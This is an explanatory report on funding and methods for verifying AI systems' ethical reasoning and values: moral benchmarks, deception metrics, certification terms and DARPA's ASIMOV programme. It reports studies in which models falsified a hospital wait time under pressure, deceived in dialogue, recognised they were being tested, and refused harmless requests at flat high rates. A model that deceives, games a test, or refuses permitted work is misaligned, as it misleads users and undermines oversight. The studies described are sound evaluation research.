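# Funding research on verifying the ethical reasoning and values of AI systems

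## What it means to verify an AI system's values

An AI system's values are the aims of its behaviour, such as telling a patient the truth, keeping a user pleased, or finishing a task by any means. Verifying them means checking the system against an exact statement of what it must or must not do, as engineers routinely do with water pipes and electrical appliances. Researchers are now trying to do this with AI systems that give advice and take actions. Most of their work concerns large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

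A large language model is a program that continues text. It contains billions of numbers, called weights, which determine what it produces from a given input. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights after each error to make later predictions slightly better. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no settled way of behaving. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further, using examples of good answers and rewards for preferred ones, until the model acts as an assistant. Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but it may not be accurate.

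### Reasoning well and acting well

An AI system can have ethical reasoning without value alignment, or the reverse. Ethical reasoning means identifying the morally relevant facts of a case, weighing them and basing a judgement on them. Value alignment means that the system's behaviour aims at what the relevant people want it to aim at.

In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar survey 69 papers that test the ethical competence of language models. They distinguish the ability to understand moral reasons from the ability to act on them, and think current models are far better at understanding. There is decent evidence that models do understand moral reasons. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), leading models wrote marking schemes for moral analyses of particular cases, and their schemes captured 83–89% of the considerations in schemes that people had written.

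A model can judge an action wrong and still take it. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) presented the same situations to small open models in two separate calls, one asking what a third person should do and the other putting the model in that person's place and asking it to choose. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital's administration office. The average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes, and the state pays a bonus for anything under 30, which covers three jobs, including hers. When asked what Dana should do, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model from the research institute Ai2, consistently picked the honest entry. When the prompt made the model Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. The model took the action it had judged wrong in one in five of the screened scenarios, more often than in matched versions without the pressure.

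The comparison is imperfect because the model could reason before judging but had to reply with a single letter when acting. Some of the gap may therefore come from the lack of reasoning, and when the model reasoned about the stakes first, its choice did move back towards its own judgement. However, *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared models' stated values with the dialogue they went on to write across 4,941 scenarios, and found that the two diverged even when the models reasoned explicitly.

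The opposite failure is obedience without insight. Reblitz-Richardson also wrote scenarios in which following a written approval rule would harm someone who was not present. Deliberation still moved OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B towards following the rule. Such a model could do well on a test of following instructions and still miss cases where the instructions cause harm.

### Six terms and one claim

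One claim to verify might be that a medical assistant never deceives patients to get them to comply. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) analyses an existing assistant of roughly this kind, a chatbot for people who have just left hospital after a stroke. It answers health questions, collects reports on recovery and nudges patients to follow medical advice. Whether patients keep to their treatment affects their risk of another stroke, and a chatbot meant to improve adherence could do so more effectively by frightening them with an exaggeration than by telling the truth.

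A specification states exactly what the system must or must not do. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for this kind of checking published by two international standards bodies, uses the looser term "specified requirement" for a need or expectation that someone has stated, in detail or in general terms. The claim about the assistant is still general. An exact version might forbid any statement about a patient's condition or treatment that contradicts the medical record or the approved guidance, and any omission of a risk the patient has asked about.

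Verification means using proof, tests or inspection to check that the system meets the specification. To verify the assistant, a team might simulate thousands of conversations with patients who refuse their tablets, then search the transcripts for breaches of the specification.

Validation checks that the specification captures what people want. The exact version above would allow the assistant to scare a patient with true but one-sided facts. If patients and doctors regard that as deception, the assistant could pass verification and still do what they wanted to prevent. Standards bodies use "validation" more broadly, for confirming that a finished product suits its intended use. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for a standard on AI testing, adds that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the user and the setting.

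Evaluation is the broadest of the terms and covers any documented attempt to determine how well something meets a set of criteria. For example, a hospital that has nurses rate three AI assistants for candour is evaluating them. Testing, which follows a fixed, repeatable procedure, is one of many ways to evaluate.

Auditing a system means gathering information about it and assessing it objectively against requirements set beforehand. ISO/IEC count a company's internal audits, whereas NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency that advises on AI policy, reserves the word for independent evaluations. An audit of the assistant might cover the developer's training records and complaint logs as well as new conversations with the model.

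Certification is a formal statement by an accountable body that a named system meets a specified standard, based on specified evidence. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the body must be a third party, independent of the provider and with no user's interest in the product, so a developer that vouches for its own assistant is making only a "declaration". A certificate applies within a set scope, its issuer can suspend or withdraw it, and it is not by itself a legal guarantee.

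*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) lists the steps for assessing ordinary products in order: a requirement, evidence, a decision on the evidence, a public statement, then surveillance to check that the statement stays true. For AI, even the terms are not settled. In August 2026, NIST was still inviting comments, in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

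### What to settle before checking the claim

"Deceives" is the hardest word in the claim to define. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the long philosophical debate over its meaning. On the traditional definition, to deceive is to cause someone to believe something false, but that includes honest mistakes. Some philosophers therefore require an intention to mislead, and some also count omissions that leave a person in error. Suppose a patient asks whether a blood thinner is safe. The assistant could say, falsely, that the drug has no side effects. It could say, truthfully, that most people take it without trouble, but leave out the risk of bleeding. Or it could repeat an error from its training text. Each answer might leave the patient with the same false belief, but which of them count as deception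 depends on the definition.

Anyone measuring deception has to decide this question. Abdulhai and colleagues had language models talk to each other in roles such as house seller and buyer, with another model as judge, and scored the conversations by several measures. A count of false statements would include the assistant's first answer but not the omission. A measure called deceptive regret adds up how far each message moves the listener's beliefs, in either direction. If an honest warning raises a patient's estimate of the chance that the drug can cause bleeding from 0.1 to 0.9, deceptive regret is 0.8, the same as for a lie that moved the estimate just as far the other way. The researchers' own measure, belief misalignment, uses the distance between belief and truth. Since the drug can cause bleeding, the truth is 1, and the warning cuts the distance from 0.9 to 0.1.

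Belief misalignment agreed with human judgements of deception better than the other measures did. In the same study, eight models deceived in about 26% of dialogue turns under seemingly harmless instructions. Those models are well out of date, and a different definition of deception would give a different figure.

None of these measures captures "to secure compliance", which is about purpose. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) includes purpose in its definition, under which a model deceives when it deliberately tries to create a belief that it considers false. To apply this definition, a tester must know what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that this is hard because a model's beliefs shift easily with the text it is given, and models readily respond to a described situation by role-playing. When a tester changes the facts in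 a prompt, the model may change its belief, start role-playing or lie, and the tester can struggle to tell which. A certificate may be more workable if it leaves out purpose and prohibits the misleading effect. This standard is stricter because the assistant would also fail for honest errors.

"This medical assistant" also needs a precise definition. Reblitz-Richardson tested two models that Meta and Ai2 had post-trained differently from the same pretrained Llama-3.1 weights. Meta's model acted against its own judgement under pressure, but the test detected no gap between judgement and action in Ai2's model, Tulu 3. A certificate for "Llama-3.1" would therefore be of little use unless it named the post-trained version. Formatting can matter too. When Reblitz-Richardson gave the Ai2 models text without the usual chat format, the gap reversed direction in scenarios with nothing at stake.

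The uses that a certificate covers matter just as much. Under European law, whether a product is a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends it for. Marsfeldt and colleagues give the example of a wooden stick, which is a food accessory in a popsicle but a medical device when sold for examining throats. A chatbot that gives general health information will probably fall outside the medical rules, but one that tailors its advice to a patient may not. By the same logic, a certificate for answering general questions about strokes would be no evidence about how the assistant treats someone who refuses treatment, when it would have the most to gain from lying.

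The parties then have to agree on evidence. An evaluator with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access can also examine its internal workings. A chain of thought full of concern for the patient is weak evidence on its own, since Snoswell and colleagues found no paper in their survey that investigated whether a model's justifications were the real basis for its verdicts. A transcript that shows no violation may also prove little if the test is not sensitive enough to detect one. Reblitz-Richardson guarded against this by ordering every model to take the wrong action and checking that the test registered it. A test can also cover too little. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, which a standard for the cord alone cannot show to be electrically safe because the heating element could still be dangerous. Testing the assistant only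 on facts about strokes would be similarly incomplete.

No finite number of honest conversations can prove the remaining word, "never", because a single deceptive conversation outside the tests would refute it. A certifier who relies on tests would have to replace "never" with a tolerated failure rate and say whether the rate applies to messages, conversations or patients. If one conversation in ten thousand were deceptive, a service that holds a million conversations a year would have a hundred deceptive ones each year.

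### Why a sorting program is easier to check

A program that sorts a list, by contrast, has a one-line specification: the output must contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. Nobody seriously disputes that specification, and a programmer can prove that the code satisfies it for every possible list.

People disagree about what an honest assistant owes a patient. If a stroke survivor asks not to hear the odds of a second stroke, two members of the same family may disagree about whether withholding them is kind or deceitful. Snoswell and colleagues argue that people can reasonably disagree about most moral problems above a certain complexity, yet 52 of the 69 papers in their review graded models against a reference answer.

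No one can list the relevant situations in advance either. Patients joke, change language, forget what they said yesterday or hand the phone to a daughter. NIST describes a combinatorial explosion of situations that an evaluator might want to test, and states that formal verification of large models is "not generally achievable". The number of inputs is only part of the problem. A sorting program can be verified for infinitely many lists partly because "in order" has a precise meaning for every list, whereas no one has defined "deceives" precisely for every conversation.

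Good behaviour can also have different causes. An assistant that tells the truth in every test may be giving weight to the patient's right to decide, but it may also be repeating phrases that earned rewards in training, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. Or perhaps no simulated patient was stubborn enough to make a lie useful. The transcripts could look identical in all these cases. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes up a distinction between moral performance, which is acceptable output for whatever reason, and moral competence, which requires the right reasons. Bad output is ambiguous in the same way. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that a model may state a falsehood because its training favoured a common misconception, or select it because it misleads. The cause hardly matters for the sorting program, because the proof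 covers every list, but it is the best guide to how the assistant will behave in conversations that nobody tested.

Developers have the fullest access to their own models, but a company that wants to sell a model has mixed motives about paying for the tests it is most likely to fail. Outside funding lets people without that stake do the work, though such research is not always financially independent of developers. For example, an OpenAI grant helped fund the survey by Snoswell and colleagues.

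## Testing moral reasoning with questions and scenarios

Researchers usually check a model's ethical reasoning with a moral benchmark, a set of cases with a procedure for scoring the answers. To build one, they choose the cases, collect judgements to compare with the model's answers, and decide how to ask the questions and score the answers. Each of these choices can change the result.

### How a moral benchmark works

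Cases come from psychology questionnaires, philosophers' thought experiments and the internet. One popular source is the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Another case might have a patient tell the stroke assistant that he does not want to know his odds of a second stroke. His daughter, who manages his medication, then asks the assistant for those odds.

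The researchers then collect reference judgements from crowd workers, experts or the forum's voters. If seven out of ten crowd workers think the assistant should refuse the daughter, "refuse" becomes the correct answer, and the answer key doesn't show that three disagreed. A model that gives this answer has predicted what most people would say, which is not the same as reasoning well. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a system that perfectly predicts how people answer maths questions. It would repeat their mistakes, such as believing that division always makes a number smaller.

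A model's answer to a moral question can depend on small details of format and wording. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral judgements did not hold up. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature review by Lazar's MINT Lab, describes a 2024 test of 20 models on dilemmas in which both options were defensible. Even the best models gave the same answer only 60–80% of the time when the researchers reworded a dilemma.

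A program can easily score verdicts by counting matches, but this reveals little about why models differ. In a study of more than 10,000 Reddit quarrels that MINT Lab summarizes, Llama 2 blamed the poster in 79.2% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the poster in 86.9%. To score reasons, researchers need a standard for what a good answer contains and a person or another model to read each answer.

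### What 69 papers tested

The survey by Snoswell and colleagues shows which of these choices are common. They searched academic databases between March and July 2025, then followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers. The search produced 69 papers, 34 of them from 2024.

All but one of the papers asked models for verdicts, and 52 (75%) compared those verdicts with a reference answer. Only 33 (48%) also asked for a justification, and 27 assessed how good the reasoning was. Ten (15%) considered whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning within acceptable bounds whether or not it matched a particular answer. Three tested whether a model could identify when it needed more information. For example, the stroke assistant might need to ask whether the father had agreed to share his records.

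Static cases, which stay the same from one test to the next, appeared in 66 papers (96%). Once published, these cases can end up in the training text of later models, which may then recall the answer instead of working it out.

Snoswell and colleagues are most concerned about what they call moral packaging, where the test writer has already picked out the facts that matter. The case about the daughter is only two sentences long, and almost everything in it is relevant. A real assistant might have weeks of messages about meals, tablets and football, with the patient's request somewhere among them and nobody to point out that it bears on the daughter's question. They call the ability to pick out such facts moral sensitivity, and compare packaged tests to doing 99% of the work for the model and then grading it on the last 1%. By their count, only one of the 69 papers in their survey gave models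 a raw stream of information, taken from text-adventure games.

### Performance and competence

A good score on prepared test cases is evidence of moral performance, but moral competence also requires the right reasons. In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published "A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models" in *Nature*. The paper discusses what it would take to show such competence. UAB Reporter (2026), a news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one co-author teaches, summarizes the argument. Haas and her colleagues think competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale, for example if hospitals used it to help allocate organs for transplant.

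The roadmap identifies three challenges, including the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate moral reasoning it has read. Its training text probably includes the well-known dilemmas and much of the commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore propose unfamiliar cases, designed so that a model cannot guess the answer people want. Their example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that relied on surface resemblance might treat this as incest, even though the case need not involve sex between relatives.

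Another challenge is moral multidimensionality, which means that many considerations can bear on a case and their importance depends on context. A model has to separate these considerations from details that don't matter. Haas and colleagues propose changing relevant and irrelevant details separately to see which changes affect the answer. They also want testers to vary the wording and format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a brief open reply. The remaining challenge is pluralism, the fact that moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life.

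UAB Reporter illustrates the difference between relevant and irrelevant details with the example of lying to a spouse. This is usually wrong but usually fine when it is part of planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A tester could turn this into a small experiment by asking whether the lie was wrong in three versions of a story. In the first, Tom tells his wife on a Monday that he is working late, but he is really gambling with their rent money. In the second, he is really preparing her surprise party. The third is the same as the first, except that it happens on a Tuesday.

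| Gambling becomes a party | Monday becomes Tuesday | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes | Verdict stays | The model responds to the purpose of the lie, or has learned that surprise parties are an exception |
| Verdict stays | Verdict stays | The model may be applying a flat rule, such as "lying is always wrong" |
| Verdict changes | Verdict changes | The purpose may matter to the verdict, but so does something irrelevant |
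| Verdict stays | Verdict changes | The verdict depends on wording or chance more than on reasons |

The tester has to run each version many times, because a model can give different answers to the same text. If a model calls the lie wrong in 60% of runs, two runs of the same question will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A single changed verdict is therefore weak evidence that the change of day had any effect.

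The pattern in the top row does not prove competence either, since surprise parties are a stock example of a harmless lie. The tester could try a less familiar reason. For example, Tom might be visiting his wife's father in prison, and she has asked him to lie about the visits because knowing about them upsets her. A model that understood why the party was acceptable should see that her request matters, even if it has doubts about the lie. If a model treated the visits just like the gambling, that would suggest it had learned the exception without the reason for it.

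*Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, by Lazar, describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues wrote requests for help in getting around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, and made sure that helping would harm nobody. They also wrote control requests that a model would be right to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all conditions, as if applying a flat rule. xAI's Grok distinguished between the cases about as poorly, but erred toward helping, including with many harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better. The result depends on the researchers' own view of which rules deserve to be broken, though GPT's nearly uniform refusal rates would be hard to defend on most views. Lazar would like to test more extreme cases, such as the orders of clearly illegitimate regimes, but expects evaluation awareness, a model's recognition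 that it is being tested, to make this difficult.

### Scoring the reasons

Kilov and colleagues tested six models on separate parts of moral reasoning. For each of 12 published cases, each model listed the morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, explained why each one mattered, reached an overall judgement and identified what further information would help. Members of the public answered the same questions. The researchers then showed pairs of answers to 590 other people, who chose the better answer for each part of the task.

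They converted the judges' choices into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that can also rank players from their match results. It gives each competitor a strength, β. If the public's strength is set at 0, the probability that a judge prefers a model's answer to the public's is 1/(1 + e^−β). GPT-4o had a β of 0.33 for identifying relevant features, so judges would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. None of the six models did significantly worse than the public on any part of the task.

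The researchers then prepared 12 new cases that avoided morally loaded language and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's β for identifying features fell from 0.14 on the published cases to −0.35 on the new ones, meaning judges would prefer its answer only about 41% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model also did significantly worse than the public, but the other three models did not.

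This reversal fits the worry about moral packaging, but it is not strong evidence because it rests on only twelve cases. The researchers used the best of several human answers to each case but each model's first answer, and different people wrote the human answers in the two experiments. The models may have seemed worse partly because the human answers were better. GPT-4o helped rewrite the new cases and was then tested on them. All six models are now well out of date.

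The judges may also be unreliable. They did not rate professional philosophers' answers significantly higher than the public's. Philosophical training may give little advantage in everyday dilemmas, or the judges may have failed to recognise better reasoning. Lazar, who co-wrote the study, now says that the dataset was too small and that irrelevant factors such as length and style often sway human raters.

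Replacing the human judges with a model creates a different problem, since a model can grade moral sensitivity well only if it is already morally sensitive. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by comparing the features each model lists as relevant to a case before and after a change that should make no moral difference. To cover a wide range of situations, the cases combine different types of moral concern with different social settings, from close relationships to distant ones.

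Lazar reports a study with this design, in which his team generated more than 4,000 cases, kept 1,000, and added irrelevant details, distracting passages or a surrounding chat transcript. The capable models still picked out much the same features, while a very small model, with half a billion weights, did badly on the noisy cases. He concludes that moral sensitivity in short texts "basically seems solved", though he accepts that the test may not be hard enough to separate good models from very good ones. The test also measures stability rather than accuracy, so a model that overlooked the father's wishes in both versions of the daughter's case would look perfectly stable.

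Even if a model lists the same features each time, its verdict may change. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, by Menghang Zhu and Lazar, cites an experiment in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear-cut cases. The two results are compatible, because a model could notice the same facts each time but weigh them differently.

*MoReBench* (2025) scores the reasons a model gives. It contains 1,000 cases and, according to MINT Lab, 23,018 criteria for judging a response, all written by experts. The model writes a moral analysis of a case, and another model marks each criterion as met or not met. The criteria have different weights. For example, an analysis of the daughter's request might earn three points for discussing the father's wishes, two for discussing her need to care for him and one for suggesting a next step. An analysis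 that omitted only her need to care for him would score four points out of six, or 67%.

On average, models met 77.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 41.5% of those for logical reasoning. MINT Lab takes this to mean that models have learned to write inoffensive answers without the reasoning that would support them.

Zhu and Lazar think much of the shortfall comes from the criteria. Under the benchmark's instructions, criteria should be ones that most good responses would meet, but many are more demanding. For example, a criterion might require an analysis to call an outcome "suitable and humane", so a response that makes the same point in other words fails. After Zhu and Lazar used two AI models to rewrite the 44% of criteria that broke the instructions, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

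The two models that did the rewriting, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the 13 that benefited. However, every model gained between 17 and 21 points, so favouritism is unlikely to explain much of the rise. The bigger problem is that no philosophers have written analyses for the same test, so nobody knows whether a score of 70% is better or worse than an expert's.

The benchmark also does little to separate strong models from weak ones. Before the rewrite, Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, scored 72.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 70.2%. When models had to write the criteria instead of the analysis, Llama 3.1 8B captured 86% of the human-written considerations, slightly more than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. This may mean that even small models know a great deal about morality, or that mentioning the right considerations is too easy a test. Zhu and Lazar say that this kind of scoring cannot establish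 whether a model's recommendation follows from the considerations it lists.

A model might know that honesty and privacy both matter without being able to work out what they require in a particular situation. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers have focused on which values models have and done much less to test whether models can work out what those values imply in practice.

### When reasonable people disagree

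Moral pluralism is the view that reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral problems. If it is correct, a benchmark with one answer per case will often penalize models for taking a defensible position.

The problem is greatest in contested cases. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' judgements with people's on real dilemmas. Models agreed with people when people mostly agreed, but did not capture the range of opinion when people were divided. The models' explanations also drew on a narrower set of values than people's did. A single average score would hide the difference between contested and uncontested cases, so a benchmark should at least report them separately.

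Taking a vote does not always produce a usable answer either. Suppose three people rank what the assistant could do when the daughter asks for the odds. Ana ranks telling her first, refusing second and asking the father third. Ben ranks refusing first, asking the father second and telling her third. Cleo ranks asking the father first, telling her second and refusing third. Two of the three prefer telling to refusing, two prefer refusing to asking, and two prefer asking to telling, so the majority preferences form a cycle. If a benchmark used these three majority votes as its answers, any model with a consistent ranking would get at least one wrong.

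Snoswell and colleagues propose judging models by whether they are reasonable, instead of against an answer key. A reasonable model gives verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. In the daughter's case, the acceptable range might include refusing politely and asking the father for permission, but not inventing a reassuring number.

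Somebody still has to decide where the range of acceptable answers ends, but people can often agree that an answer is unacceptable even when they disagree about which one is best. However, the standard is quite low. Lazar, who favours this approach, points out that a model could pass with the morality of a thoroughgoing libertarian who believes in little beyond selfish non-interference. He thinks we can accept such views in ordinary people, but is unsure whether we should accept them in a very powerful AI system.

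Researchers can test a model's consistency without agreeing on any moral answers. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes assessing the structure of a model's judgements before anyone chooses which values it should have. In one test Lazar describes, his team took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from least to most desirable outcome. A set might run from curing one patient to curing a million. The models agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time. The team then had them choose between each version and a range of unrelated outcomes. A model that prefers curing more patients should choose the cure at least as often when the number goes up.

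The best models scored only 70–80% for coherence on this test. GLM 4.5 Base, a model without post-training, scored 10%. The choices were artificial, and Lazar does not claim that they predict what models would do in real situations. An incoherent model is a poor candidate for a certificate because its answers in tested cases are weaker evidence of how it would answer in untested ones. But a coherent model could still be consistently cruel, so coherence alone is not enough to justify a certificate.

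Another option is to let the people who use a system choose its moral framework, then test whether it follows their choice. Only 13 of the 69 papers in the survey tested this ability, called steerability. A hospital could specify a code that gives patients' privacy great weight, then check that the assistant refuses the daughter and can use the code to explain why. The hospital, rather than the benchmark's authors, would then be responsible for the choice.

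A model can be steerable without being morally competent, however. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the roadmap's challenge of pluralism as a problem with the models themselves, which can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable one of their own. A model that argues equally well for any moral code would do well on a simple test of steerability, but it might also switch codes when a persuasive user asked it to. Snoswell and colleagues therefore want models to be steerable only within the bounds of common sense. A test would need to include attempts to impose an unreasonable code and attempts by users to override the hospital's code.

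Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may need an international effort to develop separate tests for different cultures. The survey found that almost all the theoretical frameworks behind existing tests came from Western philosophy and psychology. Translating those tests would not be enough. MINT Lab cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4, tested in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, scored about as well as graduate students on moral reasoning, while two weaker models did no better than chance in Hindi. The weaker models probably did badly because they were trained on too little Hindi text, so their scores are weak evidence about Indian morality.

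Local tests would not remove disagreement, because people within one country, or even one family, have different values. Such tests are more practical when an institution, such as the armed forces, has the authority to set a standard and has already written it down. ASIMOV, a US military research programme, is trying to measure how ready autonomous systems are to meet such standards.

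## A military programme to measure ethical readiness

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds early-stage research for the US military. Its ASIMOV programme pays contractors to build tests of whether autonomous weapons would behave ethically, but does not fund the weapons or the software that controls them. The programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready a particular system is to perform it, according to *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA's January call for bids. A separate set of robot-safety tests, from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), is also called ASIMOV.

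DARPA uses "military operational values" to mean the principles that guide military personnel during operations. Contractors can draw these from written sources, including military doctrine, the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which define when a force may attack.

### From principles to readiness levels

The US Defense Department's five ethical principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Nobody can measure "responsible" directly, so DARPA asked contractors to break each principle down in stages. A principle divides into key attributes, such as exercising care, and each attribute divides into values, actions and behaviours. These lead to observables, which a computer can record during a test. For a drone looking for a mobile radar, the observables might include its estimate of collateral damage, whether it checked the list of forbidden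 targets, and whether it could break off an attack.

Some of the behaviours in the announcement are things that people do. DARPA's example for "equitable" is that developers took deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. A simulated flight could not show whether they did, so an evaluator would also have to inspect the developers' records.

The observables feed into autonomy readiness levels. DARPA modelled these on technology readiness levels, a scale from the 1970s for how close a technology is to practical use. A drone might reach level 5 for "responsible" and level 8 for "equitable". DARPA left the number of levels and their definitions to the contractors, who were to set thresholds for the lower levels first.

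The comparison with technology is imperfect. An engine that works in flight will normally have worked on a test bench first, so a high level implies the lower ones. But a drone that can handle a hard ethical case, such as recognizing an enemy who is faking surrender, might still fail an easier one by firing too close to people waiting for a bus.

### Looking inside the decision

DARPA describes each test in terms of a Reference, an Instance and an Approach. The Reference is the benchmark for a class of situations, in this case the use of autonomous weapons. An Instance is one scenario, such as a search for a radar parked beside a market. An Approach is the software that must handle the scenario. DARPA compares the Reference to the parts of the US electrical code that apply to wiring a factory. An Instance would then be one safety issue in that factory, and an Approach would be the procedure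 for handling it.

The contractor runs the Approach through the Instance in a simulator and uses the Reference to score both the difficulty of the scenario and the behaviour of the software. The contractor can then add civilians, weaken the drone's communications or change the rules of engagement, and run the test again.

The final decision alone can be misleading. A drone that holds its fire beside the market may have noticed the shoppers or failed to notice the radar. DARPA therefore wants software to have "test ports", which expose the information behind a decision, such as which objects the drone detected and how much damage it expected to cause. This requires white-box access, or at least enough access to the software's internals for government testers to check the results independently.

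Test ports should also help evaluators separate ethical failures from technical ones. A drone that marks a bus as a target may have mistaken it for a missile launcher, which is a technical failure, or it may have identified the bus correctly and marked it anyway, which is an ethical one. This is a practical example of the distinction between moral performance and moral competence. But a test port helps only if the step it exposes influences the decision, which is easier to establish when software consists of separate modules than when it is one large neural network.

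### Three metrics and a missing one

DARPA also set three metrics for judging the contractors' benchmarks.

| Metric | DARPA's example | First-phase target | Second-phase target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The benchmark can measure 800 of 1,000 Instances, or 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | 30 of 50 similar Instances get the same score, or 60% | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | 100 inputs reduced to 40, or 2.5 | None | Not yet set |

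Coverage is the share of cases that the benchmark can handle. Repeatability concerns small variations, such as replacing infrared images with radar or losing one test port. Compactness rewards contractors for trimming the benchmark while keeping 90% of its first-phase coverage and meeting the second-phase repeatability target. A benchmark that covered 80% of cases in the first phase could therefore fall to 72% after trimming.

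None of these metrics guarantees that the benchmark is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. For coverage, DARPA counts a case if the benchmark measures it "correctly, or without outputting an error". The second condition is much weaker, because a program that gave every drone level 5 would never output an error.

DARPA defines repeatability as the share of trials in which the benchmark returns the correct level, but its example counts scores that match each other, whether or not they are correct. If a drone's correct level is 2 and the benchmark gives it level 6 in all 50 trials, repeatability is zero by the definition but 100% by the example.

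Small changes should sometimes alter the score, too. If a child walks into the blast radius, only a few pixels of the image may change, but an attack that was acceptable a second earlier may now be wrong. With a good benchmark, the score would stay the same when the image switches from infrared to radar, but change when the child appears. Matching scores on infrared and radar images cannot show that the score would change for the child.

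### Who decides the correct level

DARPA's definition of repeatability requires knowing the correct level for each trial, but the announcement contains no procedure for establishing it. Instead, each contractor proposes the "ground truth", the answers that a benchmark treats as correct, as part of its Reference. A contractor's mistake about ethics in those answers could therefore carry over into the scores.

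A government team checks the contractors' work and can add its own scenarios and software, which makes it harder for a contractor to succeed by picking easy cases. But the team consists of DARPA, the armed services, and government specialists in testing and simulation, so it is not an outside authority on ethics.

DARPA planned a separate advisory group on ethical, legal and societal implications, partly to bring in views from outside military values. The group would advise contractors on how to break down the principles, judge the simulated scenes from a human point of view, and review how the software behaved in each round of tests. This is the closest the programme comes to a check on validity, but DARPA promised only to review the group's input. No metric requires the benchmark to agree with the group, and the announcement has no rule for resolving disagreements between members and a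 contractor or among the members themselves.

Military lawyers, ethicists and officers could check the benchmark more directly by rating the same 50 trials without seeing its scores. If they agreed with one another but not with the benchmark, the benchmark would probably be wrong. If they couldn't agree, there might be no single correct level for the benchmark to report.

### Contracts and results

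DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December, with CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales (UNSW). The official award notice, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists CoVar's contract at $7,995,555, including all options. Kitware (2024) reported that its contract was worth $3.9 million but did not say whether that included options. The values of the other five contracts do not appear to be public.

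Duality AI (2025) announced that it is the simulation supplier for both CoVar and Kitware. If their benchmarks agreed about a drone, that would be weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same error in the simulator could have affected both.

The programme was to last 24 months, in two 12-month phases. In the first, contractors would build their benchmarks and the government team would test coverage and repeatability. The second was optional, might involve fewer contractors, and would add harder scenarios, tests of compactness and a comparison with data from real sensors. CoVar's contract dates from 10 October 2024, so two full phases would have ended around October 2026.

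As of late 2026, no results on coverage, repeatability or compactness appear to be public, and no list of contractors selected for the second phase does either. DARPA does not seem to have announced whether the programme has finished. In January 2026, its programme page, *ASIMOV*, listed aims but no results. The lack of published results is weak evidence of failure, since DARPA had told bidders to expect to need its permission before publishing, but it fits poorly with the agency's later promise that the work would be public. When DARPA announced the contracts, programme manager T. J. Klausutis said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

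The most detailed public work is a benchmark that Diller, Barnes and colleagues present in *REBAR* (2026). *REBAR* does not mention ASIMOV, but DARPA funded the work, and the researchers include the head of Kitware's ASIMOV project and several of its partners. The researchers broke the five principles down into 43 key attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observables. They then used 215 simulated set-ups to test simple software for a drone that searches for military targets.

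The drone was good at recognizing vehicles and people, and it usually completed its mission. But the separate score for bystanders showed that it often marked targets close to civilians, even in the benchmark's easy set-ups. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

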